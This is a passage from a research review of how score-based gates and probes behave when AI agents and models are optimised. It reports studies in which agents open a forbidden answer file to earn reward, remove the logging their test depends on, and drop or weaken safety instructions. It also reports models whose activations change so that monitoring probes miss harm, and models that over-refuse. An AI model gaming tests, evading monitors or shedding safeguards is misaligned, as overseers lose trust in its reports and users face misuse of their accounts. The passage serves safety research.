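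Held-out items would probably not have exposed this fault either, because the same software would have filled in the same 3s, lowering the error there too. Hu and Tang's held-out items could reveal real accuracy only because their tasks have known answers, which tests for misalignment usually lack.

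## Experiments in which gates let redundant safeguards be removed

A gate that measures task success accurately can still make an agent less safe if it accepts an edit that raises success but removes a safeguard the score doesn't cover. *Masked Erosion*, by So, Liu and Long, tested this with agents whose instructions contained four overlapping safeguards against one kind of harm. The study ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules to see which safeguards survived.

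In 393 of the loops, the researchers planted the edits by proposing in each generation to delete one of the remaining safeguards, chosen at random. The gate then accepted or rejected the deletion. In the other 18 loops, a language model rewrote the instructions freely. Most loops ran for eight generations. The gate usually compared the old and new instructions on a fresh batch of 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap.

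### The traps and the safeguards

Some of the agents worked in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps such as Gmail and Amazon. Each agent acted for one user and had notes containing passwords. In a trap task, the note for the app the agent needed held another user's working password. An automatic audit recorded harm if the agent used that person's account for anything beyond logging in.

The four safeguards were owner names on every note, a password check (use a noted password only if it matches the user's own), an account check after logging in, and a general rule never to act for anyone else. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, found that adding owner names cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. Task success was a poor guide to harm in that study, because 29 runs passed the benchmark's official check while using someone else's login.

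The other agents cleared out old files in OpsSim, a simulated computer service. The traps there were notes suggesting a shortcut that would also delete something still in use. The most important safeguard was an instruction to ask the owner before deleting.

### Margin

Liu and Long call an agent protected if it does harm in at most 5% of trap tasks. Its margin is the smallest number of further safeguards whose failure would push harm above 5%. To find the margin, they measured harm under all 16 possible combinations of the four safeguards.

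The table follows one order of deletion in AppWorld, with a DeepSeek model as the agent.

| Safeguards left | Trap tasks with harm | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 2 |
| Password check, account check, general rule | 0.8% | 1 |
| Account check, general rule | 5.8% | 0 |
| General rule | 16.7% | 0 |
| None | 69.2% | 0 |

Deleting the owner names halves the margin but hardly changes the harm, because the password check is enough protection on its own. The researchers call such a deletion masked. By definition, the agent is still protected after a masked deletion, so it does harm in at most 5% of trap tasks. If a gate tests the agent on k of these tasks, the chance that it detects any harm is at most 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 19% for four tasks.

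In practice the chance was lower still. Masked deletions caused new harm in about 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42% for deletions that left the agent unprotected. A four-task check would detect the harm from a masked deletion about 6% of the time. Comparing each version with all its predecessors prevents bio-creep, but it would not solve this problem because there is almost no measured decline to detect.

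### Drift and selection

With the harm hidden, the gate's decision depends almost entirely on task success. Let g be the average gain in success per task from a deletion, σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a single task, and n the number of tasks in the batch. The size of the gain relative to the noise is then

z = g√n / σ

A greedy gate accepts the deletion if the new version solves more tasks, which happens with probability approximately Φ(z), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. A gate with a significance test also requires the lead to be larger than chance would normally produce, so it accepts with probability approximately Φ(z − z_α), where z_α is the extra lead required, measured in standard errors. For a test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.645.

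| z | Greedy gate | Gate with a 5% significance test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 84% | 26% |
| 1.645 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 91% |

When z is near zero, a deletion passes only by luck. Liu and Long call this drift, a term from population genetics, and a significance test largely prevents it. When z is large, the deletion passes because the agent solves more tasks without the safeguard. This is selection, and a significance test cannot prevent it because the improvement is real. The formulas are approximate, partly because they ignore ties, which a greedy gate rejects.

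Safeguards often reduce how many tasks an agent completes, because asking permission takes time. In some OpsSim loops, the agent had only three steps per task. Within that limit, the DeepSeek agent solved all ordinary tasks with no safeguards and 30% with all four. With four steps, the safeguards did not reduce the share of tasks solved in the initial measurements.

The table shows how many loops ended up unprotected at some point. Luna and Sol are versions of GPT-6 and GPT-6.1.

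| Setting | Agent | Greedy gate | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | DeepSeek | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| AppWorld | Luna | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| OpsSim, four steps | DeepSeek | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| OpsSim, three steps | DeepSeek | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| OpsSim, three steps | Luna | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| OpsSim, three steps | Sol | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In AppWorld with DeepSeek, no deletion had a clear effect on success. The greedy gate accepted 48% of the deletions, and four of its six loops lost every safeguard. The significance test accepted 4%, but it was so strict that it would have accepted an edit that truly raised success by 7.5 points only 8% of the time. The test slows drift but doesn't stop it, and a projection from the measured acceptance rates gives a 19% chance that the agent will be unprotected by generation 64.

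In the three-step OpsSim loops, deletions brought large gains, and the significance test accepted many of them. For DeepSeek, Luna and Sol, asking the owner was the only safeguard that was sufficient on its own. The test accepted its deletion in 15 of the 20 cases where all four safeguards were still present.

Better statistics would not stop a gate from letting safeguards be removed. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, present a gate that cut the share of accepted updates that made the agent worse from 46% to 3%. But they define "worse" by task score, so deleting a safeguard counts as a good update if it raises the score. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) states the general problem: "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away".

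### Why larger batches removed more safeguards

As in the previous section, larger test sets make the winning score more accurate, but measuring success more accurately also makes it easier to detect that a safeguard reduces success. Because z is proportional to √n, a batch four times as large doubles z.

Liu and Long tested this by varying how much one OpsSim safeguard reduced task success. Agents had four steps, and on some tasks they failed because the owner never replied when asked for permission. With reductions of 0, 3, 8, 15 and 32 percentage points, loops with a significance test and 40-task batches lost protection in 0, 0, 1, 6 and 4 of six cases, respectively.

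When the safeguard lowered scores by 15 points, all six agents lost it with 40-task batches and kept it with 20-task batches. The difference comes from the test, which counts only tasks that one version solves and the other fails. Here those were the tasks with a silent owner, and the version without the safeguard solved all of them. Four wins out of four would happen by luck 6.3% of the time, which is too often to pass a 5% test, but five out of five would happen only 3.1% of the time and would pass.

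A deletion therefore passes if the batch contains at least five tasks with a silent owner. If 15% of tasks have a silent owner, a batch of 20 has a 17% chance of containing that many, and a batch of 40 has a 74% chance. The smaller batch size protected the safeguard only because it provided too little evidence against it. The result was also somewhat lucky, since the researchers' simulation had predicted that about two of the six 20-task loops would fail.

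With batches of 120 tasks, five of six agents lost their protection at a penalty of only 3 points, whereas none had with batches of 40. This result is less reliable because the larger batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 decisions to accept a deletion at penalties of 3 and 8 points.

The researchers registered their predictions about batch size before running these loops, and those predictions came true. Of the 177 predictions they registered across the whole study, 113 came true, 49 failed, 9 were partly right, and 6 could not be scored. Only 7 of the 14 tests behind the main claims came out as predicted, though none of the misses reversed a claim. The researchers had originally predicted selection in the AppWorld experiments, but the effect failed to replicate, and they explained the results as drift only afterwards.

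### What checking for harm missed

An obvious improvement is a gate that checks for harm as well as success. In AppWorld, one gate rejected any deletion that caused new harm on the trap tasks in its batch. It detected new harm in 14 of the 18 proposed deletions that would have left the agent unprotected, but in only 2 of the 29 masked deletions. One of its six loops ended with the agent unprotected, compared with five for the greedy gate.

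A more thorough gate ran 120 extra trap tests on each new version. None of the six loops that used it ended unprotected, but five finished with a margin of 1. In a version of OpsSim with only one safeguard against each trap, the same gate rejected all 23 deletions that a greedy gate had accepted, and every agent kept its full set of safeguards. A large enough harm test can therefore protect a safeguard that has no backup, but it cannot show whether a backup has been lost.

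The loss of redundant safeguards mattered when a weaker model received the same instructions. In one loop, the gate that checked its batch for harm accepted three deletions in a row, leaving only the password check. With the remaining instructions, the DeepSeek agent misused passwords in 2.5% of trap tasks, while the weaker model, the open-weight Qwen3-30B, did so in 57.5%.

| AppWorld gate | Average final margin | Misuse under Qwen3-30B |
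|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.33 | 48% |
| Harm check on the batch | 0.83 | 40% |
| 120 extra harm tests | 1.17 | 21% |
| Significance test | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the owner names. It misused passwords in 2 of 200 runs with the names and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with the names alone, and in 89 of 200 without the names. Safeguards that are interchangeable for one model may not be for another, so a margin measured with the first model is only a rough guide to safety with the second.

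This demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but the deployment is rather artificial because Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so people would have little reason to use it for them. Luna and Sol could do the tasks, but with these models, losing the backups raised misuse by only about 2.5 points among agents still protected under DeepSeek, and the true effect could be zero.

Other studies had mixed results on how well safety instructions carry over between models. *SHE* (2026) reports that instructions developed with one model also improved safety on three others. In *SafeEvolve* (2026), the benefit was weakest on the smallest model. *Enmo Safety* (2026) reports that clauses learned on one model did not transfer, and recommends gating the instructions separately for each model.

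### Without planted deletions

Most of the deletions were planted, so the experiments show how gates respond to deletions but not how often real optimisers would propose them. They also cover only two environments, with one kind of harm in each. The loops with free rewriting give some idea of what happens when deletions aren't planted, although the researchers asked the model to reduce the work needed to follow the instructions.

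The model usually weakened a safeguard instead of deleting it, for instance by telling the agent to check the account only if it was unsure who owned the password. Of the ten edits to safety text that the gates accepted and the researchers retested, seven relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points, so the weakening was at least partly due to selection by the gates.

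Liu and Long also ran GEPA, the prompt optimiser from the previous section, three times without asking it for cheaper instructions. It kept every password rule word for word, but in two runs it rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored passwords. The DeepSeek agent still followed the rules and did no harm, but Qwen3-30B misused passwords in 2 of 40 runs with one rewrite and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 under the original instructions. The cases involved only a few different tasks, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

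Additions can also be safe separately but unsafe together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found 43 such pairs of updates. In its example, one update lets Bob see any stored bank account and another stores an account, which Bob can then see. It also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though every pair was safe. A gate that tests each update against the original instructions would miss all of these combinations.

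Similar evidence comes from computer code. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise programs repeatedly, with a gate that rejected any revision in which a security scanner found new vulnerabilities. By the scanner's measure, no program got worse. But a separate language model found that 20.8% of the final programs had more hidden security problems than the originals, compared with 12.5% without the gate. The increase could be due to chance, but the gate clearly didn't prevent the problem. In one case, the revising model deleted a function that checked users' input, and the scanner didn't flag the deletion because another protection was still in place.

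An agent can remove something its monitor depends on. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a self-improving agent that was supposed to stop inventing the results of tools it had never used. The agent removed the logging that the test relied on, so it scored highly without solving the problem.

Some safeguards may not matter to a strong model. In a simulated shop, So, Liu and Long deleted the instruction to get the customer's consent before changing anything, and the DeepSeek agent still asked before all 136 changes. Losing a safeguard matters when the model would not avoid the harm unprompted and the remaining protection later fails.

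### Two remedies

One remedy is to freeze the safety text so that the proposer cannot change it. In four AppWorld loops with free rewriting, this kept all the original safeguards in place, and the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks still rose from 40% to 72.5%. Misuse under Qwen3-30B was 1.9%. In three-step OpsSim, the researchers froze only the instruction to ask the owner. All six agents stayed protected, but task success was 5 points lower than with the greedy gate.

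Freezing requires the developer to know which text matters. In one loop, the model left the frozen rules alone but added a tip elsewhere discouraging "extra profile/account checks". A language model that looks for weakened safeguards could help but is not very reliable. One such judge flagged 17 of GEPA's rewrites of the password rules, but only 2 of those relaxed a check. It also missed the change to the notes that led to harm under Qwen3-30B.

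The other remedy is to test each candidate with one safeguard removed at a time, and accept it only if the agent stays protected in every case. This directly tests whether the backups work. In AppWorld, none of the six loops ended unprotected, and task success did not suffer. Misuse under Qwen3-30B was 4%, compared with 21% for the gate that used a similar number of runs for ordinary harm tests.

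In three-step OpsSim, this gate kept all six agents protected by retaining three safeguards. Each safeguard lowered task success, however, and the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks was 35 points below that of agents from the greedy loops. Each test used only 30 trap tasks, so a version with a true harm rate of 10% would still pass 18% of the time. The gate also tests whether safeguards work but doesn't compare their wording with the original. In all three loops where a language model rewrote the text freely, the gate let the password check become weaker.

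## Experiments comparing training with and without a gradient through the monitor

None of the gates in those experiments passed a gradient through its monitor, so the results can't show how much leaving out the gradient helps. Measuring that requires training models against the same monitor with and without the gradient, which researchers have so far done mostly with probes.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples so that a high total indicates some property of the text, such as harmfulness. They usually judge the probe by its AUROC, the measure called AUC in the medical simulations. For a harmfulness probe, this is the chance that a random harmful answer scores higher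 than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

### Two ways to lower a probe's score

Suppose a developer penalises a model by the average probe score of its answers. Let π(τ) be the probability that the model gives answer τ, and z(τ) the probe's score for that answer. Both depend on the model's weights, because the probe reads the model's own activations. In a simplified form of the equation that Fel and colleagues derive, the gradient of the penalty ω is

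∇ω = E[ z(τ) · ∇ ln π(τ) ] + E[ ∇z(τ) ]

where E is an average over the model's answers. These are the two parts mentioned earlier: the first changes which answers the model gives, and the second changes how the probe scores a given answer.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are harmful, and the monitor scores these 5 and the rest 1, so the average is 2.6. Training could lower the average to 1.8 by making harmful answers half as common. It could also alter the activations until the same harmful answers score only 3, which would leave the model as harmful as before. Detaching the score removes only the gradient term that directly trains the activations to score lower.

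A gate accepts or rejects each candidate by its total score, though it puts neither term into the weight changes. If the probe reads the candidate's own activations, the candidate can pass because its answers have changed or because its activations have. The mean accepted step follows the gradient of the whole score, so it includes both effects. Suppose candidates' average scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points from differences in their answers and, independently, 1 point from differences in their activations. A gate that accepts any fall in the score lowers it by about 1.8 points per accepted update, 1.4 from changed answers and 0.4 from changed activations.

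Training with a detached score is therefore an imperfect substitute for a gate, because it optimises the answers far more efficiently and, unlike a gate, doesn't favour altered activations.

### What happened to the original probe

In the first of their two main comparisons, Fel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt included a range containing the target and an instruction not to open a file that held the exact answer. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could earn full reward either by learning this pattern or by opening the file.

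Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score for forbidden file-opening from the reward, the behaviour nearly disappeared, and the model ended up solving 96–98% of the puzzles honestly, with or without a gradient through the probe. The improvement carried over to chess puzzles the model had never trained on, where it opened a similar forbidden file in at most 0.4% of episodes, compared with 30% for the original model.

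The second comparison used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that complied with most harmful requests. Here the probe supplied the whole training signal, apart from a term that kept each model close to its original behaviour on other tasks.

In both comparisons, the researchers then ran the same texts through every trained model and applied the original probe, so any change in the probe's accuracy came from changes in the activations. For the puzzles, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probe's accuracy on forbidden actions and its accuracy on permitted actions. Guessing also gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

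| | Puzzles, 150 updates (balanced accuracy) | Harmful requests, 50 updates (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe before training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Original probe, trained with the gradient | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Original probe, trained without it | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| New probe, fitted after training with the gradient | 0.97–0.98 | 0.84–0.86 |

On harmful requests, the original probe's AUROC fell by 0.23 to 0.29 with the gradient and by only 0.01 to 0.03 without it. To isolate the cause, the researchers added the original probe's gradient to a training signal that had acted only through the model's answers. This lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 on one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 on the other. Each harmfulness setting had only one run, so the small differences between methods mean little, but the large drop with the gradient appeared on both models.

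Leaving out the gradient preserved the probe's accuracy much better than the quality of the answers. In longer runs, a frozen copy of the original model read the answers and supplied the score, so training could not improve the score by altering activations. After 400 updates on one model and 1,000 on the other, the original probe's AUROC was still about 0.85, and the harmfulness score was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the models responded to harmful requests with long moralising passages or strings of refusals, and they answered only 40% and 58% of safe questions that resembled harmful ones. A gate that checked only for harmfulness would have accepted both models.

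Using a frozen copy in a gate would remove the 0.4 points in the earlier example that came from altered activations. But it would also remove the main reason for using a probe to look for misalignment, which is that a candidate's own activations might reveal something its answers don't.

### When developers refit the probe

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They always passed the gradient through the probe, and compared a fixed probe with one updated after every change to the model.

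Training against a fixed probe drove the penalty to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40, compared with about 0.70 for the untrained models. This is roughly what MacDermott would expect from training on a test. Harmfulness fell much further when the probe was updated during training. In a separate experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model, training against updated probes raised an honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. So training on a monitor can improve behaviour, at least if the monitor is updated as the model changes.

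The trained models' harmfulness scores improved, but the models hardly ever refused outright. They often produced garbled text or misread the request, and one answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas. The answers in the honesty experiment remained coherent.

The word "monitorability" in the paper's title refers to how well a new probe performs when the researchers fit it after training. For harmfulness, the new probe's AUROC was 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.88–0.89 before training. For dishonesty, it was 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. Fel and colleagues also found that a new probe worked well after this kind of training, while the old one failed. In both papers, the information was still in the activations, but the original probe no longer detected it reliably.

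A developer who uses one probe to accept or reject many updates depends on the original probe, unless they refit it before each test. Refitting is fairly easy for harmful text, because the developer can run the same labelled examples through each new model. It is much harder for a hidden aim, because there may be no reliable examples.

Frequent refitting may also push a feature into a form that a linear probe can barely detect. In a very small network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed every linear trace of a feature while training continued. When they did this at least every ten steps, a linear probe could find almost no trace of it, yet the network still used the feature and a nonlinear probe recovered it almost perfectly. This supports the warning in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* about retraining a probe every few steps. Libon and colleagues saw no such effect in much larger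 models, though their training runs were fairly short.

### Monitors also go stale by themselves

A probe can fail after an update even if nobody has trained or selected against it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes for four properties, including harmful requests and private information, on two open-weight models. Duan then updated the models in twelve common ways, without using the probes' scores to choose any update, and tested the original probes on the updated models.

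Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and left AUROC below 0.70 in about 14%. The typical loss from fine-tuning was 0.04 to 0.06. Probes for private information lost the most and probes for refusal the least. New probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, so fine-tuning had usually moved the information, as in the experiments with a gradient.

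AUROC also doesn't change when an update raises every score by the same amount, since the answers keep the same ranking. This matters a great deal for a gate, because many more answers then cross its fixed threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying models with other public versions. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and at least halved in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in any case.

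A shift like this could make a gate reject a run of good updates or accept a run of bad ones. False alarms are fairly easy to correct. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tested it, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target without new labels. But the reset doesn't guarantee that the probe still catches as many harmful prompts.

These results imply that when a probe's AUROC falls in an experiment on gating, the gate may account for only part of the loss. Suppose the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.82 over a series of gated updates. If the same number of ungated updates would have lowered it to 0.85, the gate accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.08 loss.

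The same problem affects the harmfulness comparison. Fel and colleagues included runs without a harm penalty, in which the original probe stayed at 0.87. But the only remaining training term kept the model close to its original behaviour, so these runs don't show how an equally large change made for an unrelated purpose would have affected the probe. The drop of 0.01 to 0.03 without the gradient is smaller than the typical drop Duan found after ordinary fine-tuning, so it may have nothing to do with the penalty.

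Selection can nevertheless turn random drift into a bias. If a developer makes five equally harmful candidates, and drift shifts their average scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest-scoring candidate will on average have drifted about 1.2 points in the lenient direction. An ungated series drifts just as much per update, but in no consistent direction. To detect the bias, researchers would have to compare gated and ungated series after the same number of accepted updates.

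### Filtering examples, answers and whole models

Fel and colleagues also tried two filters that act on something smaller than an update, with poor results. For one of them, in the puzzle experiment, they discarded the attempts that opened the forbidden file and computed each weight change from the rest. This prevented the behaviour in only one of three runs. The method may have been unreliable because discarding an attempt removes its reward but doesn't penalise it.

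The other filter acted on training data. A standard stage of training had made a model more likely to abandon its answers when a user objected, although a language model judged fewer than 1% of the training examples to be sycophantic. Removing 30,000 pairs of examples flagged by a sycophancy probe reduced the behaviour only slightly. A gate on the finished model would have had an advantage here, because the behaviour was much easier to detect in the model than in the data.

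The closest experiment to a gate on whole weight updates is the search by AI agents described earlier, reported in full in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Each candidate was a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for about half an hour using a method an agent devised. The agents saw benchmark scores, but no gradient from the benchmarks reached the models.

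When the agents worked against a single benchmark, their methods did far better on it than on held-out benchmarks. One team tried to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the data it was processing. On the benchmark the team could see, its best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two related held-out benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 12% and closed it by 2%, respectively.

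The researchers then repeated the test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Three teams, each with a different benchmark, trained and scored 453 candidates. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but on the benchmarks they had not seen, the average change for each team's winning candidate was within 0.03 of zero.

In this test, a second gate rejected models that refused too many harmless requests. The rejected methods had closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 95% on another, compared with 29% and 43% for the accepted methods. Selecting on benchmark results alone would therefore have favoured models that refused nearly everything.

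The winning methods from the main experiment carried over to held-out tests, but most of the benefit may have come well before the end of the search. Chen and colleagues separately audited a few methods from different parts of the leaderboard, and the worst behaviour in each conversation was rated from 1 to 10.

| Problem | Untrained model | Method near the middle of the leaderboard | Winning method |
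|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Obeying hidden instructions | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The winner's curse would produce this pattern, but so would small models that had already become about as safe as they could. The researchers tested only four methods per problem and treat the result as an open question.

The study also shows that a lenient gate can accept models that consistently lose general ability. A check on general ability rejected a model only if the confidence interval for its score lay entirely below that of the untrained model. With 200 test prompts, the score for following instructions had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points for a model to be rejected. The winning method lowered this score on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and every one of these models passed. Detecting a fall of about 6 points would take around 800 prompts.

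In a smaller study in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and gates rejected those with certain side effects, such as making the model more aware that it was being tested. The best solution scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because Sonnet 5 searched for solutions that scored well on that same audit.

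### The comparison that is still missing

Chen and colleagues had no control group in which the same agents produced updates without any selection among those updates. They also didn't measure whether selection had made the benchmarks less accurate as monitors. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that uses a probe to accept or reject a long series of weight updates and compares the result with both training without the probe and training with a gradient through it.

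The number puzzles would suit such an experiment, because a log shows whether the model opened the forbidden file. At each step, researchers could make ten candidate updates from different random samples of attempts. One group of runs would keep a candidate at random, and another would keep the candidate with the lowest probe score. A third group would train on the probe's score with a gradient through the probe, and a fourth would train on the score without that gradient. All four groups would start from the same model and make the same number of updates.

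Afterwards, the researchers would compare how often each model opened the file. They would also apply the original probe to a fixed set of texts, check its false alarms at the original threshold and fit a new probe. The runs that kept a random candidate would show how much the probe deteriorates without selection. Any further deterioration in the runs that kept the lowest-scoring candidate would be due to the gate.

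The gate would have to start early and act often, because ordinary training made the model open the file every time within ten updates. Once all the candidates do the same, the gate has no better one to choose. The runs with ten candidates per step would also need about ten times as much training as the others.

The experiment would also need many runs to detect a small effect. If the original probe's AUROC varied between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, it would take about 35 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02. Detecting a loss as large as the one Fel and colleagues found with the gradient would take only a few runs.

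## Records of competitions and leaderboards where many entries were tried

Researchers have not yet run that experiment, but machine learning competitions have been selecting entries by score for years. On Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, participants receive test cases without the answers and submit predictions for all of them. Kaggle shows each entry's score on part of the test set on a public leaderboard. It keeps the scores on the rest secret until the competition ends, then uses them to decide the winner. Because the private scores are held out, comparing them with the public scores shows how much selection has inflated the public ones.

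### Climbing a leaderboard with random entries

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that a participant can get a good public score without studying the data. In a task with two possible answers, the participant submits many entries of random guesses and keeps those that score at least 50%. The final entry gives the majority answer among the kept entries for each case. Each kept entry agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages.

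When k random entries are combined using their exact scores on n public cases, the gain in public accuracy grows as √(k/n). With 1,000 entries and 4,000 cases, the combined entry should get about 61% of the public cases right, but only 50% of the private ones. Keeping the best of the 1,000 entries would give about 52.6% on the public cases. A proposer that can see and combine many exact scores can therefore inflate its public result far more than best-of-n selection would.

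Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if an entry beats the participant's previous best by more than a set step, and rounds the score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of one point and a best score of 70%, the Ladder reports 70% for an entry that scores 70.8% and 71% for one that scores 71.4%.

Even one-bit verdicts can leak a test set, as the medical simulations showed, because T verdicts allow about 2ᵀ different histories. The Ladder rules out most of these histories, because a score between 0 and 1 can rise by a step of 0.05 only about 20 times. For 10,000 entries, this reduces the number of histories the proof must cover from 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to about 2⁴³¹. With k entries, n test examples and a well-chosen step, the error in the reported best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the participant chooses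 the entries. No method can guarantee an error below the order of (log k/n)^(1/2).

A second version of the Ladder sets the step automatically, to one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. When Blum and Hardt attacked both systems with random entries, Kaggle's exact scores became badly inflated, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected from luck. On average, only seven or eight of 1,000 random entries set a new record, so the attacker has few useful entries to combine.

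The protection is weaker under some conditions likely for a gate. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. A developer who runs several AI agents against one small monitor could face both problems.

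The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues protects a test set by adding noise to the answers it gives. In the worst case, this supports quadratically more queries than exact scores do, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019).

### What happened on Kaggle

Real participants did much less harm than the attack. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 entries from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's own scoring. The leading entries had done slightly worse on the public cases than on the private ones, so the Ladder had no inflation to remove.

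Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 entries each. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private accuracy was mostly within two percentage points, and about as likely to be negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. One had not split its test cases randomly, and three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 cases. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people.

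An average over all entries can hide the winner's curse, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% of entries in the four largest accuracy competitions. Two showed little sign of a gap between public and private scores. In the other two the gap was about one point, and in one of these the private scores were higher. In a more sensitive test, the researchers compared each gap with what a random split of the cases would produce. Unexpectedly large gaps were most common among the top entries and least common among each team's first entry. Selection would produce this pattern, but the test is hard to interpret because similar entries share the same luck. Some inflation probably occurred, but usually less than one point.

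The size of the test sets explains much of this. The largest of these competitions had 35,247 entries and 249,344 public cases. If all the entries had been equally good, with independent errors, the luckiest would have scored only about 0.4 points too high. But size alone would not have stopped an attack, since Blum and Hardt's method would reach about 58% on a task with two answers, given the same number of random entries and cases. They suggest that participants who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their best one are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

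Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum, but note that a reliable recommendation needs broader research. A monitor with 200 questions is far below that minimum. A monitor with 4,000 transcripts written from seven scenarios could be as weak as the test with seven people.

Automated searches seem to overfit more often than Kaggle's participants did. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined programs that tune a learning algorithm's settings. It found at least a little overtuning in about 40% of runs, meaning that the final choice did worse on new data than an earlier one.

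### A new test set for ImageNet

Researchers had compared image classifiers on the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs for most of a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. On a new version of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, it was 3 to 15 points lower.

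The pattern across models suggests that this drop is not the severe overfitting it resembles. If years of selection had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, but the ranking hardly changed and the better models lost slightly less. The best ImageNet model led AlexNet, the oldest well-known network in the comparison, by 26.4 points on the old photographs and by 28.2 on the new ones.

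Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were simply harder. They had asked paid workers whether each photograph showed the object it was supposed to, and tried three ways of using the answers:

| Photographs chosen | Average agreement among workers | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Agreement of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
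| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels and came from the same pool, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points. The experiment can't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

A gate that compared two models would nearly always have given the same result on either test set, but a gate with a fixed threshold of 75% would have passed many of the models on the old photographs and none on the new ones.

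One reason for the lack of overfitting may be that the models were so alike. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of photographs. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. When two models make nearly the same mistakes, a lucky choice of photographs helps both, and neither gains much advantage over the other.

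Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could test on the 50,000 photographs and still be 95% sure that every score was within one point of the truth. A standard calculation gives about 257,000 models, and allowing for the similarity between models raises this about fourfold. Both figures apply when nobody uses earlier scores to design later models. A separate theorem covers the case where people do, and similarity allows more tests there too.

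### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

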